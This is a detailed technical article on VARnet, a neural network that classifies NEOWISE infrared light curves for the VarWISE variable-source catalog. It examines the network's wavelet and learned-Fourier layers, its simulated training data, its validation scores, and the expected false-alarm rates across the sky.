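A convolutional layer slides a short row of weights along the series. At each position, it multiplies the nearby values by the weights and adds the products. Weights of −1 and 1, for example, give the change from each reading to the next. Training sets the weights. Because the layer uses the same few weights at every position, it is less likely than a fully connected layer to memorize its training examples. The network also applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. Without such a step, stacked layers could do no more than a single layer.

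The softmax formula is

confidence in type i = e^(νᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(νⱼ)

where νᵢ is the network's final number for type i. If the four numbers are 0.2 for null, −1.0 for transient, 2.5 for pulsator and 0.8 for transit, the confidences are 0.08, 0.02, 0.76 and 0.14. VARnet would report a pulsator with a confidence of 0.76. Paz sorts his candidates by this value, but it isn't necessarily the chance that the answer is right. That depends on how closely the training examples resemble real light curves, and on how common each type is in the sky.

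### The wavelet step

A wavelet is a short wave that is close to zero everywhere except around one moment. The wavelet transform compares the series with many copies of the same wave, each stretched and shifted:

ψ(x) = (1/√α) × Ψ((x − β) / α)

Here Ψ is the original wave, α is the stretch and β is the position. Because each copy of the wave is short, the result shows when a change happened as well as how fast it was. This makes wavelets useful for detecting eclipses and outbursts.

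In practice, the program uses a pair of filters. One produces the "approximation", a smoothed and shortened version of the series, and the other produces the "detail", which contains the rapid changes. The simplest wavelet, called Haar, takes the readings two at a time. Apart from a scaling factor, its approximation is the average of each pair and its detail is half the difference. Suppose that a steady star has one low reading:

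0, 0, 0, −6, 0, 0, 0, 0

The approximation is 0, −3, 0, 0 and the detail is 0, 3, 0, 0. The second pair of readings stands out in both, and adding and subtracting its approximation and detail values recovers the original readings, 0 and −6. The transform loses no information, so it doesn't remove noise by itself. It separates fast changes from slow ones, and later layers can give less weight to whichever part is less useful.

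Paz trained the network with each of ten wavelets for up to 500 rounds. The table gives the lowest cross-entropy loss reached with each wavelet. This loss is lower when the network assigns higher probability to the right answers.

| Wavelet | Lowest loss | Training round |
|---|---|---|
| Biorthogonal 2.2 | 0.252 | 36 |
| Symlet 4 | 0.281 | 38 |
| Haar | 0.307 | 28 |
| Reverse biorthogonal 5.5 | 0.308 | 206 |
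| Coiflet 3 | 0.316 | 112 |
| Daubechies 4 | 0.320 | 51 |
| Coiflet 1 | 0.351 | 30 |
| Daubechies 8 | 0.354 | 203 |
| Biorthogonal 1.3 | 0.394 | 58 |
| Discrete Meyer | 1.05 | 2 |

For a single light curve, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the confidence in the correct type. A loss of 0.252 corresponds to a typical confidence of 0.78 in the correct type, and the runner-up's 0.281 corresponds to 0.76. Guessing evenly among four types would give a loss of 1.39. The table is good evidence against the discrete Meyer wavelet, which did only slightly better than guessing and stopped improving after the second round. The differences among the other wavelets are modest, and Paz gives only one result for each, so the table is weak evidence that biorthogonal 2.2 is better than symlet 4. Repeated training runs could well change the order near the top.

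Biorthogonal 2.2 does have a property that suits this search. Its detail filter compares a reading with the average of the readings on either side, so a steady level or a straight slope gives zero, while a sudden dip or spike gives a large value. In mathematical terms the wavelet has two vanishing moments. (Paz describes vanishing moments as the points where the wave crosses zero, but the term refers to the simple trends, such as a constant or a slope, that the wavelet ignores.)

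The filters ignore the time between readings. The detail filter compares a reading at the end of a visit with one taken six months later just as it compares readings taken three hours apart. Foster (1996), in *Wavelets for Period Analysis of Unevenly Sampled Time Series*, warned that with uneven data, a wavelet transform often responds more to the number and spacing of the readings than to actual changes in the signal. This is a serious problem for measuring a period from the transform, but it matters less for deciding whether a star varies at all. A steady star's readings differ only by random noise, which looks much the same however long the gaps are, so the gaps shouldn't make the star appear variable. If a star does vary, however, the observing schedule affects the pattern the network receives.

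### From the Fourier transform to 700 learned frequencies

Wavelets are less suited to a smooth variation that continues through the whole light curve. For this, VARnet uses a modified version of the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how closely a series matches waves of different frequencies. For a series x of N values, the ordinary transform is

X(k) = (1/√N) × Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N)

where n runs from 0 to N − 1, i is the square root of −1, and k is the number of complete cycles that the wave makes over the whole series. Paz prints this formula without the k in the exponent. As printed, it would give the same answer for every frequency. The matrix that follows it in the paper is correct, so this is an error in the text and not in the method.

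The four readings 1, 0, −1, 0, which make up one complete cycle, illustrate the transform. For each k, the formula multiplies the readings by the four numbers in the table's second column, adds the results and divides by √4, which is 2.

| k | Multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, −i, −1, i | 1 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, i, −1, −i | 1 |

The transform finds the single cycle at k = 1. The value at k = 3 is its mirror image, which always appears when the readings are real numbers. The formula as printed would give 1 for all four results, so the transform would contain no information about the frequency.

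The multipliers form a matrix with N rows, one for each frequency, and N columns, one for each reading. A light curve of 216 readings therefore gives 216 results, and one of 2,000 gives 2,000. The fully connected layers can't handle this variation because they take a fixed number of inputs.

Paz's solution starts from the fact that every entry in the matrix has the form e^(zkn), where z = −2πi/N. The exponent is the product of k, which depends only on the row, and zn, which depends only on the column. The whole matrix can therefore be built from two lists of numbers:

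u = (0, 1, 2, …, N − 1)

v = (0, z, 2z, …, (N − 1)z)

Multiplying every entry of u by every entry of v gives a table of exponents, the outer product uvᵀ. Raising e to each exponent gives the Fourier matrix, apart from the factor 1/√N.

The list v must have N entries because there are N readings, but u can have any length. In VARnet it has 700 entries, so the transform becomes

𝔉(k) = (1/√N) × Σₙ e^(uₖvₙ) a(n), for k = 0 to 699

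where a is the series that arrives from the earlier layers. The result has 700 values for each channel, regardless of how many readings went in. Paz calls this the Finite-Embedding Fourier Transform.

The 700 frequencies are also adjustable. They start out evenly spaced, with

uₖ = αₖ(N − 1) and αₖ = k/700

and training then moves them to wherever they help most. Substituting uₖ into the exponent gives −2πiαₖn(N − 1)/N, which is almost exactly −2πiαₖn. The number αₖ is therefore the frequency in cycles per reading, and it means nearly the same thing for a short light curve as for a long one. This lets a single set of learned frequencies serve every object.

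The starting frequencies are closely spaced for typical NEOWISE objects but sparse for long light curves. A steady wave in a series of N readings produces a peak about 1/N wide, while the starting frequencies are 1/700 apart. With 216 readings, the average for the clusters, a wave that falls exactly between two of the frequencies still registers at 96 percent of its full strength. With 2,000 readings, it registers at only about 22 percent. Many of the 700 frequencies are also redundant until training moves them, because for real-valued input those above half a cycle per reading nearly mirror those below it, as k = 3 mirrored k = 1 in the example.

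Padding may cause another small distortion. Paz's description of the input suggests that N in the factor 1/√N is the padded length of the batch. If so, a star with 250 readings would produce results half as large in a batch padded to 1,000 as in one padded to 250. The same star could then receive slightly different confidences depending on the other stars in its batch. Grouping light curves of similar length would largely prevent this and save computing time.

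### Is it faster than the fast Fourier transform?

Multiplying by the full Fourier matrix takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, a standard shortcut, needs only about N log₂ N. Paz writes that his version, which takes about 700 × N, is potentially faster still. Because 700 is fixed, its cost does grow more slowly as the light curves get longer, but this has no practical effect at the lengths that NEOWISE produces:

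| Readings | Full matrix (N²) | Fast Fourier transform (N log₂ N) | VARnet's transform (700N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | 46,656 | about 1,700 | 151,200 |
| 2,000 | 4,000,000 | about 22,000 | 1,400,000 |

VARnet's transform takes about 90 times as many operations as the fast Fourier transform for an average light curve, and about 64 times as many for one with 2,000 readings. The two would take the same number of operations only if log₂ N, where N is the number of readings, reached 700, which would require about 10²¹¹ readings. For light curves with fewer than 700 readings, even the full Fourier matrix takes fewer operations than VARnet's transform.

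The calculation's main advantages are that its output has a fixed size and that it is easy to run in parallel. All the light curves in a batch are padded to the same length, so the program can build one matrix and apply it to all of them in a single large multiplication, which graphics processors do very well. A fast Fourier transform could also give a fixed output if the program padded every light curve to, say, 2,048 readings, and it would need only about 22,500 operations for each. But the program would have to shorten longer light curves, and training could not adjust the transform's frequencies. Paz does not compare the two approaches, so it is unclear how much the learned frequencies improve the results.

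### Cycles per reading are not periods

In the Fourier step, n is a reading's place in the sequence. The formula doesn't use the reading's date, so the frequencies can't be converted directly into periods in days.

If a star brightens and fades every 1,000 days and has 12 readings per visit, with a visit every six months, one cycle covers about 66 readings and the star appears at a frequency of 0.015 cycles per reading. At a higher ecliptic latitude, with 30 readings per visit, the same star would appear at 0.006. Removing bad readings also shifts the frequency because later readings move up in the sequence.

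Short periods are harder to detect. A star with a half-day period completes about 0.23 of a cycle between consecutive readings. When the telescope returns six months later, the star is at an effectively random point in its cycle, but the wave in VARnet's formula continues as though no time had passed, so the signals from different visits partly cancel. With 21 visits, the combined signal at that frequency is typically only about a fifth as strong as it would be without the gaps. Some of the lost signal spreads to nearby frequencies, where the convolutional layers after the Fourier step can recover it.

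The time channel supplies some of the missing information. Its values hardly change during a visit and jump by about 0.045 between visits, so the first convolutional layers can tell a sudden change within hours from a difference between two visits. The jumps recur once per visit, so the Fourier step could in principle pick up how many readings a typical visit contains. Timing within a visit is much harder to use because two readings 0.115 days apart differ by only 0.00003 in this channel. To measure a half-day period, the network would have to build its own waves from these tiny differences, which its design does not make easy.

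ATAT, a 2024 network for light curves in six bands, includes the dates more directly. According to its page on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, ATAT combines each reading with learned sine waves that depend on the time of observation, before its later layers compare the readings with one another.

VARnet doesn't need exact periods because it only has to classify an object as steady, having had a single outburst, or varying throughout. For the continuous variables, Paz and colleagues search for a period afterwards using the actual observation dates.

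### Speed, and the models Paz rejected

Other kinds of network can also turn a series of any length into a fixed set of numbers. A recurrent network takes the readings one at a time and updates an internal memory after each. Paz found that recurrent networks, including the common LSTM (long short-term memory) type, did worse than other methods when some light curves had tens of readings and others had thousands. Processing the readings in order also makes it harder to use a graphics processor efficiently.

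Attention, the method behind ATAT and today's large language models, compares every reading with every other. A light curve of 2,000 readings has 4 million such pairs. Paz reports that attention slowed the network significantly and was difficult to train. He gives no figures for either alternative, so his tests show what worked best in his setup but not which design is best for NEOWISE data in general.

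The finished network classified a batch of 4,096 light curves, each with about 2,000 readings, in 216 milliseconds on an NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 graphics processor with 22 gigabytes of memory. At that average of about 53 microseconds per light curve, a single processor would take about 6.7 hours to classify all 456 million clusters. Most NEOWISE light curves are much shorter, so the calculation could be faster, provided that the program doesn't pad them to the length of a few long ones. In a batch padded to 2,000 readings, an average light curve would be 89 percent zeros.

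Handling the data takes far longer than running the network. In the 2024 trial in Orion, the classification step took 112 seconds, but the network's calculations took only 0.41 seconds of that. The rest went on loading the light curves and moving them on and off the graphics processor. Paz scaled up the 0.41 seconds to estimate that the network would need 20.5 minutes for the full ten-year table. Scaling up the whole classification step in the same way gives about 94 hours on that one computer.

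## Training on simulated light curves and testing on 231 real sources

VARnet learns from labeled examples. The training program gives the network a light curve, compares the predicted type with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. This requires far more examples than Paz had. He could find only about 40 known transients with usable NEOWISE data. Eclipsing binaries and pulsating stars were easier to find, but still too few to train even a medium-sized network. He therefore trained VARnet on artificial light curves and kept the real ones to test it.

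The program generates new curves throughout training, so the network never gets the same one twice and can't memorize them. The network can still learn patterns that exist only in the simulation, and would then do worse on real stars.

### How the program makes a light curve

The program chooses a function for the star's true brightness over time, calculates its value at the times when NEOWISE might have observed the star, and adds random noise to each value.

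The simulation picks a normal W1 magnitude for the star between 6 and 16, with faint values more likely because most stars are faint. It also picks a number of readings per visit between 10 and 50, places them 0.115 days apart, and leaves a gap of 170 days before the next visit. A ten-year curve has about 23 visits and roughly 230 to 1,150 readings. The spacing is a simplification. Paz calls 0.115 days the telescope's orbital period, but a 95-minute orbit is 0.066 days.

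The program picks the measurement uncertainty at random between 0.0001 and 0.1, regardless of the star's brightness. Bright stars usually have smaller relative errors, but Paz wanted to cover exceptions, such as bright stars in front of a glowing background. He gives no unit for these numbers, but they are probably fractions of the star's flux, because in janskys the typical error for a magnitude 14 star would be more than 60 times its flux. If they are fractions, even the noisiest simulated star has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10, but the VarWISE search accepts readings with a ratio of 4.

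Each type of object has its own brightness function:

| Type | Shape of the light curve | What the program varies |
|---|---|---|
| Null | Constant | Only the brightness, timing and noise |
| Transient | One rise and a slower fade | Start date, duration (600 to 3,000 days), sharpness and speed of decay |
| Transit | Flat, with two dips in each orbit | Period (0.1 to 25 days), length of the dips, depth of the main dip (from 3 times the noise up to 60 percent of the light), depth of the second dip (0.2 to 0.9 times the first) |
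| Pulsator | A smooth wave that repeats exactly | Period (0.1 to 500 days), number, height and position of the peaks |

The program simulates a pulsator by dividing one cycle into about 100 points, placing one to five spikes on them at random, and blurring the spikes into a smooth wave. Paz did not try to copy the known light-curve shapes of Cepheids or other pulsating stars, because neural networks benefit from varied examples.

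### A simulated outburst, step by step

The formula for a transient imitates the look of real outbursts, not their physics:

ℓ = 1 / (x s √(2π)) × exp(−(arsech(x) − u)² / (2s²))

Here x is the time since the outburst began, divided by the outburst's duration. The parameter u, between 1 and 3, sets the speed of decay, and s, between 1 and 2, sets the sharpness. The inverse hyperbolic secant, arsech, falls from infinity at x = 0 to zero at x = 1. During the outburst, the star's flux is its normal flux multiplied by 1 + ℓ.

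(In the first factor, Paz prints the time itself instead of x. If that time were in days, no outburst could brighten a star by more than about 2.5 percent, yet a later line of his program looks for readings 25 percent above normal. The program therefore probably uses the fraction.)

In this example, a star of magnitude 14, which has a flux of 0.777 millijanskys (mJy), has an outburst that lasts 1,000 days, with u = 2 and s = 1. Each visit has 18 readings, and the first visit comes 60 days after the outburst begins.

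| Days since the start | x | ℓ | Flux before noise (mJy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.060 | 2.14 | 2.44 |
| 232 | 0.232 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| 404 | 0.404 | 0.89 | 1.47 |
| 576 | 0.576 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 748 | 0.748 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| 920 | 0.920 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The outburst peaks around day 100 at 3.4 times the normal flux, but the light curve doesn't include the peak because it falls between two visits. The program then adds noise. If the uncertainty is 4 percent of the normal flux, or 0.031 mJy, a reading on day 232 that falls 1.2 standard deviations low comes out at 2.06 mJy instead of 2.10.

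For half of the transients, the program also deletes every reading that is less than 25 percent above the normal flux. This imitates stars that are too faint for NEOWISE except during an outburst. In the example the limit is 0.97 mJy, so the first four visits remain, the fifth loses some readings, and all the other visits are removed.

With these settings, simulated outbursts brighten a star by a factor of about 2 to 16 at their peak. They all last at least 600 days, long enough to span three or more visits.

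The pseudocode Paz published can't be exactly what he ran. It swaps the 0.115-day and 170-day steps, so almost every reading would fall in a separate visit. It allows eclipses to block up to 75 percent of the light, while his text sets the limit at 60 percent. It also draws the uncertainty given to the network separately from the one used to generate the noise, which would make the network's uncertainty channel useless. VARnet's good results on real stars suggest that the program he ran did not have the first or third error.

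### What the simulation leaves out

All the simulated noise is Gaussian and independent between readings. A Gaussian error exceeds 5 standard deviations only about once in 1.7 million readings, so a simulated constant star almost never has an extreme reading, and the network can learn that extreme readings always mean a real change. In the NEOWISE data, extreme readings often come from artifacts. When Paz ran VARnet on real sky data, it reported an unusual number of transients, which he traced to artifacts that IPAC's software had not removed.

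Real errors can also affect many readings of one star in the same way. Paz and colleagues found one such case while checking the VarWISE catalog. When a source lies near the sharp edge of a bright nebula, IPAC's software sometimes records it as much fainter than it is. The stated uncertainty increases too, but not enough to account for the error. Such a source looks variable to a network trained only on light curves with accurate uncertainties.

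Blended stars are a harder problem to solve with simulated data. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026), which uses data from a NASA planet-hunting satellite, notes that much of the information needed to recognize a blend is in the images, including the exact position of the source and the stars around it. A network that receives only a light curve lacks this information, however good its training examples are. The same study warns that detectors trained on simple synthetic light curves, or tested on cataloged eclipsing binaries, may have had a much easier task than they will face in practice. VARnet was trained on simple synthetic light curves, and cataloged binaries make up a large part of its test.

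The simulation also has no irregular variables. Its pulsators repeat perfectly, unlike active galactic nuclei, many young stars and some long-period variables. VARnet can detect such objects only if they look enough like one of the types it was trained on.

*Simulation-Based Pretraining and Domain Adaptation for Astronomical Time Series* (2025) tested networks that estimate redshift, a measure of a galaxy's distance, on both simulated and real light curves. The best network's estimates explained 58.0% of the variation in redshift (R² = 0.580) on simulated light curves, but only 43.1% on real ones from the Zwicky Transient Facility. Estimating redshift is a much more delicate task than detecting that a star varies, so VARnet's performance could drop less between simulated and real data.

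Starting from real observations can reduce the difference. *MALLORN* (2025) does this for outbursts at the centers of galaxies, converting light curves from the Zwicky Transient Facility into artificial ones for a survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory. Paz had too few real transients to do the same, but he could have added artificial outbursts, eclipses and pulsations to the plentiful NEOWISE light curves of constant stars. The training data would then have included real artifacts, blends and correlated errors.

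### Training the network

Paz trained VARnet with AdamW, a common method that adjusts each of the network's weights by an amount that depends on that weight's recent history. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, which makes the network less likely to rely too heavily on a few of them. Paz tested several methods and searched over their settings before choosing a learning rate of 0.000085, which controls the overall size of the adjustments.

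The network reached its best scores after 53 rounds of training and 1.06 million different light curves, or 20,000 per round.

### The 231 real sources

To measure VARnet's accuracy, Paz assembled a validation set of real objects with the help of Kirkpatrick:

| Type | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Eclipsing binaries | 48 | The General Catalogue of Variable Stars |
| Pulsating stars | 49 | The same catalog, including Cepheids, RR Lyrae stars and several kinds of long-period variable |
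| Transients | 34 | A list of novae in the Milky Way kept by the astronomer Koji Mukai |
| Constant sources | 100 | Random positions across the sky |

Paz included variable sources only if their changes were visible by eye in the W1 light curve, and constant sources only if no variation was visible. The transients had to have erupted after NEOWISE began observing in December 2013.

The table below gives VARnet's scores on this set. Precision, recall and F1 are averages in which each type has equal weight, so the 34 transients count as much as the 100 constant sources. The number of mistakes is calculated from the accuracy.

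| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four types | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.914 | 92.2% | 18 |
| Same answers, counted only as variable or constant | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 97.4% | 6 |
| Three types, after retraining | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 97.4% | 6 |

The second row matters most for a search. Its scores are possible only if VARnet labeled 2 of the 100 constant sources as variable and 4 of the 131 variables as constant. The other 12 mistakes in the first row were variables that it detected but assigned to the wrong type.

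These are good results for a network trained only on simulated light curves. They show that the simulation is realistic enough for VARnet to recognize clear examples of ordinary variables.

### Why Paz merged pulsators and eclipsing binaries

Most of the confusion was between pulsators and eclipsing binaries. In binaries called W Ursae Majoris stars, the two stars are so close that they touch. Their light rises and falls continuously and smoothly, much like that of a short-period pulsating star. But the simulated binaries have constant light between distinct dips, so a real W Ursae Majoris star may look more like a simulated pulsator than a simulated binary.

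Paz merged the two types in both the simulation and the validation set, then trained the network again. The VarWISE team makes the finer distinction later, after folding the light curves on their periods. Even then, Paz and colleagues could not tell from the shape of the light curve whether a few of their RR Lyrae candidates were W Ursae Majoris stars.

The merger raised the F1 score from 0.914 to 0.980 because the network no longer had to separate two types that it often confused. The merger did not make VARnet better at detecting variability. The retrained network's scores imply that it classified all 34 transients correctly and mistook nothing else for a transient, so its six mistakes were all between constant sources and continuous variables. The original network also made six mistakes between constant and variable sources.

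### What the validation set can't show

With only 231 sources, the error rates are uncertain. Six mistakes are consistent with a true error rate between about 1 and 6 percent for sources like these. For constant sources, two mistakes in 100 are consistent with a rate between about 0.2 and 7 percent, and where the rate falls in that range matters a lot in a search of 456 million clusters. The perfect score on transients is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that misses 8 percent of outbursts would still have about a 6 percent chance of getting all 34 right.

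Paz inspected the sources by eye, which also made the test easier because it removed doubtful cases, such as variables whose changes barely exceed the noise and constant stars with misleading artifacts. Paz hoped VARnet would detect weak variability that simpler methods discard, but a set of visibly variable stars can't test this. The test set also contains no active galactic nuclei or supernovae.

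Another problem is that Paz apparently used the same sources to choose the model and to measure its accuracy. He mostly calls them a "validation set" but sometimes a "test set", and he does not describe a separate set for a final check. He chose the training round with the best scores and the wavelet with the lowest loss. He also scaled the simulated uncertainties by a random factor between 0.4 and 0.6 because this gave the best performance, but he does not say which data he used to judge that.

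Choosing a model this way tends to inflate its score. Suppose that ten equally good versions of a network would each make ten mistakes on average in a test like this one. If their mistakes were independent, the best of the ten would typically make only about five, by chance. In practice, the versions would often fail on the same difficult sources, so the effect would be smaller. VARnet's true accuracy on similar objects is probably somewhat lower than reported, but the paper gives no way to tell by how much.

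*Fifteen years of the variable infrared sky with the WISE Transients Project* (2026) describes another search of the WISE data, which used a test that avoids some of these problems. The team adds artificial sources to the data and checks how well its software recovers them. It can then estimate how many real objects the search misses and correct for this when studying whole populations. Paz does not report a test of this kind, so his paper doesn't show how VARnet's chance of detecting a star depends on the star's brightness, its period or how much it varies.

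### The trial in Orion

In his trial on 25 square degrees of Orion, Paz ran the whole procedure, from raw detections to classified objects. The ten-year table has about 3,006 times as many rows as the 62.8 million in the trial, so multiplying each time by 3,006 gives a rough estimate for the whole sky on the same computer:

| Step | Time in the trial | Estimate for the ten-year table |
|---|---|---|
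| Clustering | 287.47 seconds | 240 hours |
| Classification, including data handling | 112.44 seconds | 94 hours |
| The network's calculations alone | 0.41 seconds | 20.5 minutes |

The 20.5 minutes is the only estimate that is Paz's, and he says it covers only the network's calculations, which took about a thousandth of the trial's total running time. By the same method, the complete procedure would have taken about two weeks.

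Paz's estimate assumes only that the share of usable rows is the same everywhere as in Orion. He writes that it assumes every row belongs to a real source, but the trial's rows included false detections too. The estimate is plausible as a measure of the network's speed. In the separate speed test, VARnet processed about 38 million readings per second. At that rate, the 98 billion readings in the final clusters would take about 43 minutes, not counting the zeros added to shorter light curves.

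The estimate for clustering was too low. Even if all 32 processor cores had been busy throughout the trial, 240 hours would amount to 7,680 core-hours. The full run took 28,028, over 3.5 times as many. The processors may have differed, but clustering time also grows faster than the number of rows, and the full run had to process a border around every piece of sky.

### The first finds

Paz also ran the procedure on other parts of the sky and examined detections near the top of the list, where VARnet's confidence was highest. In Orion it recovered V1403 Orionis and another known eclipsing binary, CRTS J054306.5-024247, which has a period of 3.89 days. These recoveries show that the whole procedure, starting from the unsorted rows, works on real data. But Paz does not report how many detections he checked or how many were false, so readers can't calculate an error rate from his examples.

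The uncataloged eclipsing binary shows that a detection still needs follow-up work. VARnet detected only that the source varied. Paz had to check the catalogs himself and use a separate program to find the 5.877-day period, and he still calls the dip only a possible transit.

Two of the objects VARnet found differ from anything in its training data. Every simulated binary has a second dip at least a fifth as deep as the first, but 2MASS J01542169-5944445, the star with a possible white dwarf companion, shows only one dip per orbit. The outburst in the galaxy LEDA 358365 was visible during a single visit, while the simulated outbursts span at least three. VARnet can therefore recognize at least some objects outside the range of its examples.

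The match with AT 2023lkp is strong evidence that this outburst was real, but not that it was a supernova. Astronomers use the prefix AT ("astronomical transient") for events whose type they have not yet confirmed from a spectrum.

A detection in another galaxy, LEDA 174461, is less clear. Paz found a period of 30.368 days but was not fully convinced by the folded light curve. Six such periods total 182.2 days, almost exactly the half year between NEOWISE visits, so the telescope would have returned at nearly the same point in the cycle each time. The observing schedule can easily produce a period like this. Sharper images also show two other objects close to the galaxy, though Paz concluded from the WISE data that the brightness changes came from the galaxy's nucleus. Active nuclei normally vary irregularly, so a strict 30-day cycle is even less likely.

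The detections Paz describes outside Orion all lie in the far southern sky, more than 50 degrees from the plane of the Milky Way. Stars are sparse there and blends are relatively rare, so these detections don't show how well VARnet works in crowded regions.

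## From 40 million flagged sources to 1.9 million candidates

VARnet labeled about 40 million of the 456 million clusters as transients or continuous variables, roughly one in eleven. Paz and colleagues looked through these sources and found real variables among the high-confidence detections, but many of the lower-confidence ones were spurious or barely rose above the noise. Further cuts removed about 95 percent of the flagged sources.

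| Stage | Sources left | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 456,124,525 | |
| Flagged by VARnet | about 40 million | 8.8% |
| After cuts on confidence and brightness statistics | 2,028,986 | about 5% |
| After removing sources brighter than W1 magnitude 7.5 | 1,918,082 | 94.5% |

The 2,028,986 sources in the third row consist of 1,955,496 continuous variables and 73,490 transients. The team does not divide the 40 million by type, so it is unclear which type lost the larger share of its sources.

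### Why a 98 percent score still gives millions of false alarms

The version of VARnet used in this search scored 98.0 percent in Paz's test, but 131 of the 231 test sources were variable, whereas nearly all sources in the sky are constant. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Catalogue of Mid-infrared Variable Sources from unTimely*, put the ratio at about 100 constant sources for each variable one. Sokolovsky, Gavras and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative performance of selected variability detection techniques in photometric time series*, used seven sets of observations from other telescopes with a similar ratio, in which 1,251 of 127,539 objects were variable, or about 1 in 102.

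The table below applies the same error rates to the test set and to the sky. It assumes that VARnet detects 127 of 131 variables and wrongly flags 2 of 100 constant sources, which fits its test scores.

| | Test set | Whole sky |
|---|---|---|
| Variable sources | 131 | 4.5 million |
| Constant sources | 100 | 451.6 million |
| Variables flagged | 127 | 4.4 million |
| Constant sources flagged | 2 | 9.0 million |
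| Share of flagged sources that really vary | 98% | 33% |

Constant sources are so numerous that their false alarms outnumber the real variables two to one, even though each constant source is no more likely to cause a false alarm than before.

VARnet flagged three times as many sources as this calculation predicts. Even if the 40 million flagged sources included all 4.5 million variables, the other 35.5 million would be 7.9 percent of the constant sources. Some of these may be real variables too weak to confirm, but VARnet probably made mistakes more often in the full search than in the test. That would be expected, since the test set left out doubtful cases.

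### Why 100 constant sources are too few

VARnet's published averages are consistent with it having flagged anywhere from 2 to 5 of the constant test sources. Allowing for chance, the true rate at which it flags similar sources could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 11 percent. Over the whole sky, that would mean between 1 million and 50 million false alarms.

Even with no mistakes on 100 constant sources, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3 percent, or 13.5 million false alarms. If something never happens in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug researchers use this "rule of 3" for side effects that don't appear in a trial.

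For 90 percent of the final catalog to be real, no more than about 190,000 constant sources, or about 1 in 2,400, could pass the whole selection. To demonstrate a rate that low, the team would need to run about 7,100 constant sources through VARnet and all the later cuts without any passing. Those sources would also have to be a fair sample of the sky, including ones that are hard to judge by eye.

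### The cuts on confidence and brightness

Paz and colleagues required a minimum confidence but do not give its value, so nobody can reproduce the selection exactly from the paper. They also chose two statistical thresholds by testing them on known variable objects. This test can show how many real variables a threshold would lose, but not how many false alarms it would let through.

The thresholds depend on the label that VARnet gave the source:

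Continuous variables: IQR(J) > (3 + 2λ) × mean σ, with more than 120 readings

Transients: max(J) > (5 + 5λ) × mean σ, with more than 20 readings

J is the set of the source's W1 fluxes, σ is the stated uncertainty of each flux, and IQR is the interquartile range. The number of readings is for the whole light curve. The maximum is presumably measured from the source's median flux, as in VARnet's own input. Otherwise almost any source with a signal-to-noise ratio above 5 would pass. (The paper introduces the numbers of readings with "if", which could also mean that sources with fewer readings skip the test. This is unlikely, because the worst light curves would then get through most easily.)

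The quantity λ makes the thresholds stricter near the plane of the Milky Way, where the team found many more false alarms. The plane has more stars to cause them, and blending is worse there. Galactic latitude is the angle above or below the plane, and λ rises steadily from 0 at 10 degrees to 1 at 0 degrees:

λ = 1 − |b| / 10

where b is the latitude in degrees. The stricter thresholds cover about 17 percent of the sky. Because λ depends only on latitude, they are the same in the direction of the Galactic Center, where crowding is worst, as in the opposite direction, where it is much milder. They also make candidates sparser near the plane, in addition to the losses from blending during clustering.

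Random noise alone should almost never pass either test. A steady source with accurate uncertainties has an interquartile range of about 1.35σ. With 216 readings, chance typically changes this by only about 0.1σ, so a value of 3σ is practically impossible. In the transient test, because of the earlier 4-sigma cut, a steady source can reach 5σ only if its readings scatter at least 1.25 times as widely as their uncertainties indicate. Most remaining false candidates must therefore have extra scatter, for example from a blended neighbor, an artifact or an underestimated uncertainty.

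However, the cuts also remove small real changes. To pass at λ = 0, a star that brightens and fades in a smooth wave must vary by about 4.5 times the uncertainty between its brightest and faintest points. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, that is about 23 percent of the star's light. In the plane of the Milky Way, the same star would have to vary by nearly 40 percent.

### One source at two latitudes

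The table uses an invented star of W1 magnitude 14.5, which has a flux of 0.49 millijanskys (mJy). The star has 240 readings with a mean uncertainty of 0.020 mJy and an interquartile range of 0.076 mJy. The table also shows what would happen if the star instead had a single outburst that peaked 0.150 mJy above its median.

| VARnet's label | Measured value | Threshold at λ = 0 | Threshold at λ = 1 |
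|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous variable | 0.076 mJy | 3 × 0.020 = 0.060 mJy (passes) | 5 × 0.020 = 0.100 mJy (fails) |
| Transient | 0.150 mJy | 5 × 0.020 = 0.100 mJy (passes) | 10 × 0.020 = 0.200 mJy (fails) |

The star would enter the catalog as a continuous variable only if it were more than 6 degrees from the plane, where λ is below 0.4, and as a transient only if it were more than 5 degrees away.

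The quasar in the earlier example of VARnet's input would fail everywhere, because its interquartile range is only about 2.5 times its uncertainty.

### What the cuts probably exclude

Paz and colleagues do not list the kinds of real variable objects that these cuts remove, so the losses described here are inferred from the formulas unless otherwise stated.

A transient that NEOWISE could see during only one ordinary visit would have 12 to 16 readings, so it could pass the clustering step but not the 20-reading cut. The sources most likely to be lost this way are stars that are normally too faint for NEOWISE and briefly flare into view. An outburst in a galaxy that is always visible can still pass, because the galaxy's other readings count toward the 20. So can a flare closer to the ecliptic poles, where a single visit can supply more than 20 readings.

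The minimum of 120 readings for continuous variables equals about ten full visits out of 20. This minimum probably excludes many stars near the telescope's faint limit, which appear in only some of the exposures.

The search may also miss binaries with short eclipses because the interquartile range excludes the faintest quarter of the readings. If a star spends less than a quarter of its time in eclipse, deeper eclipses hardly change the range. The table below assumes accurate uncertainties, constant light between eclipses, and eclipses much deeper than the noise.

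| Share of readings in eclipse | Interquartile range |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.35σ |
| 10% | 1.56σ |
| 20% | 2.02σ |
| 24% | 2.66σ |

The range reaches 3σ only when the share is just under 25 percent. Sokolovsky and colleagues describe the same weakness in a similar measure, the median absolute deviation, which does not respond to the rare eclipses of Algol-type binaries. Algol-type binaries are pairs of well-separated stars whose light is almost constant between eclipses.

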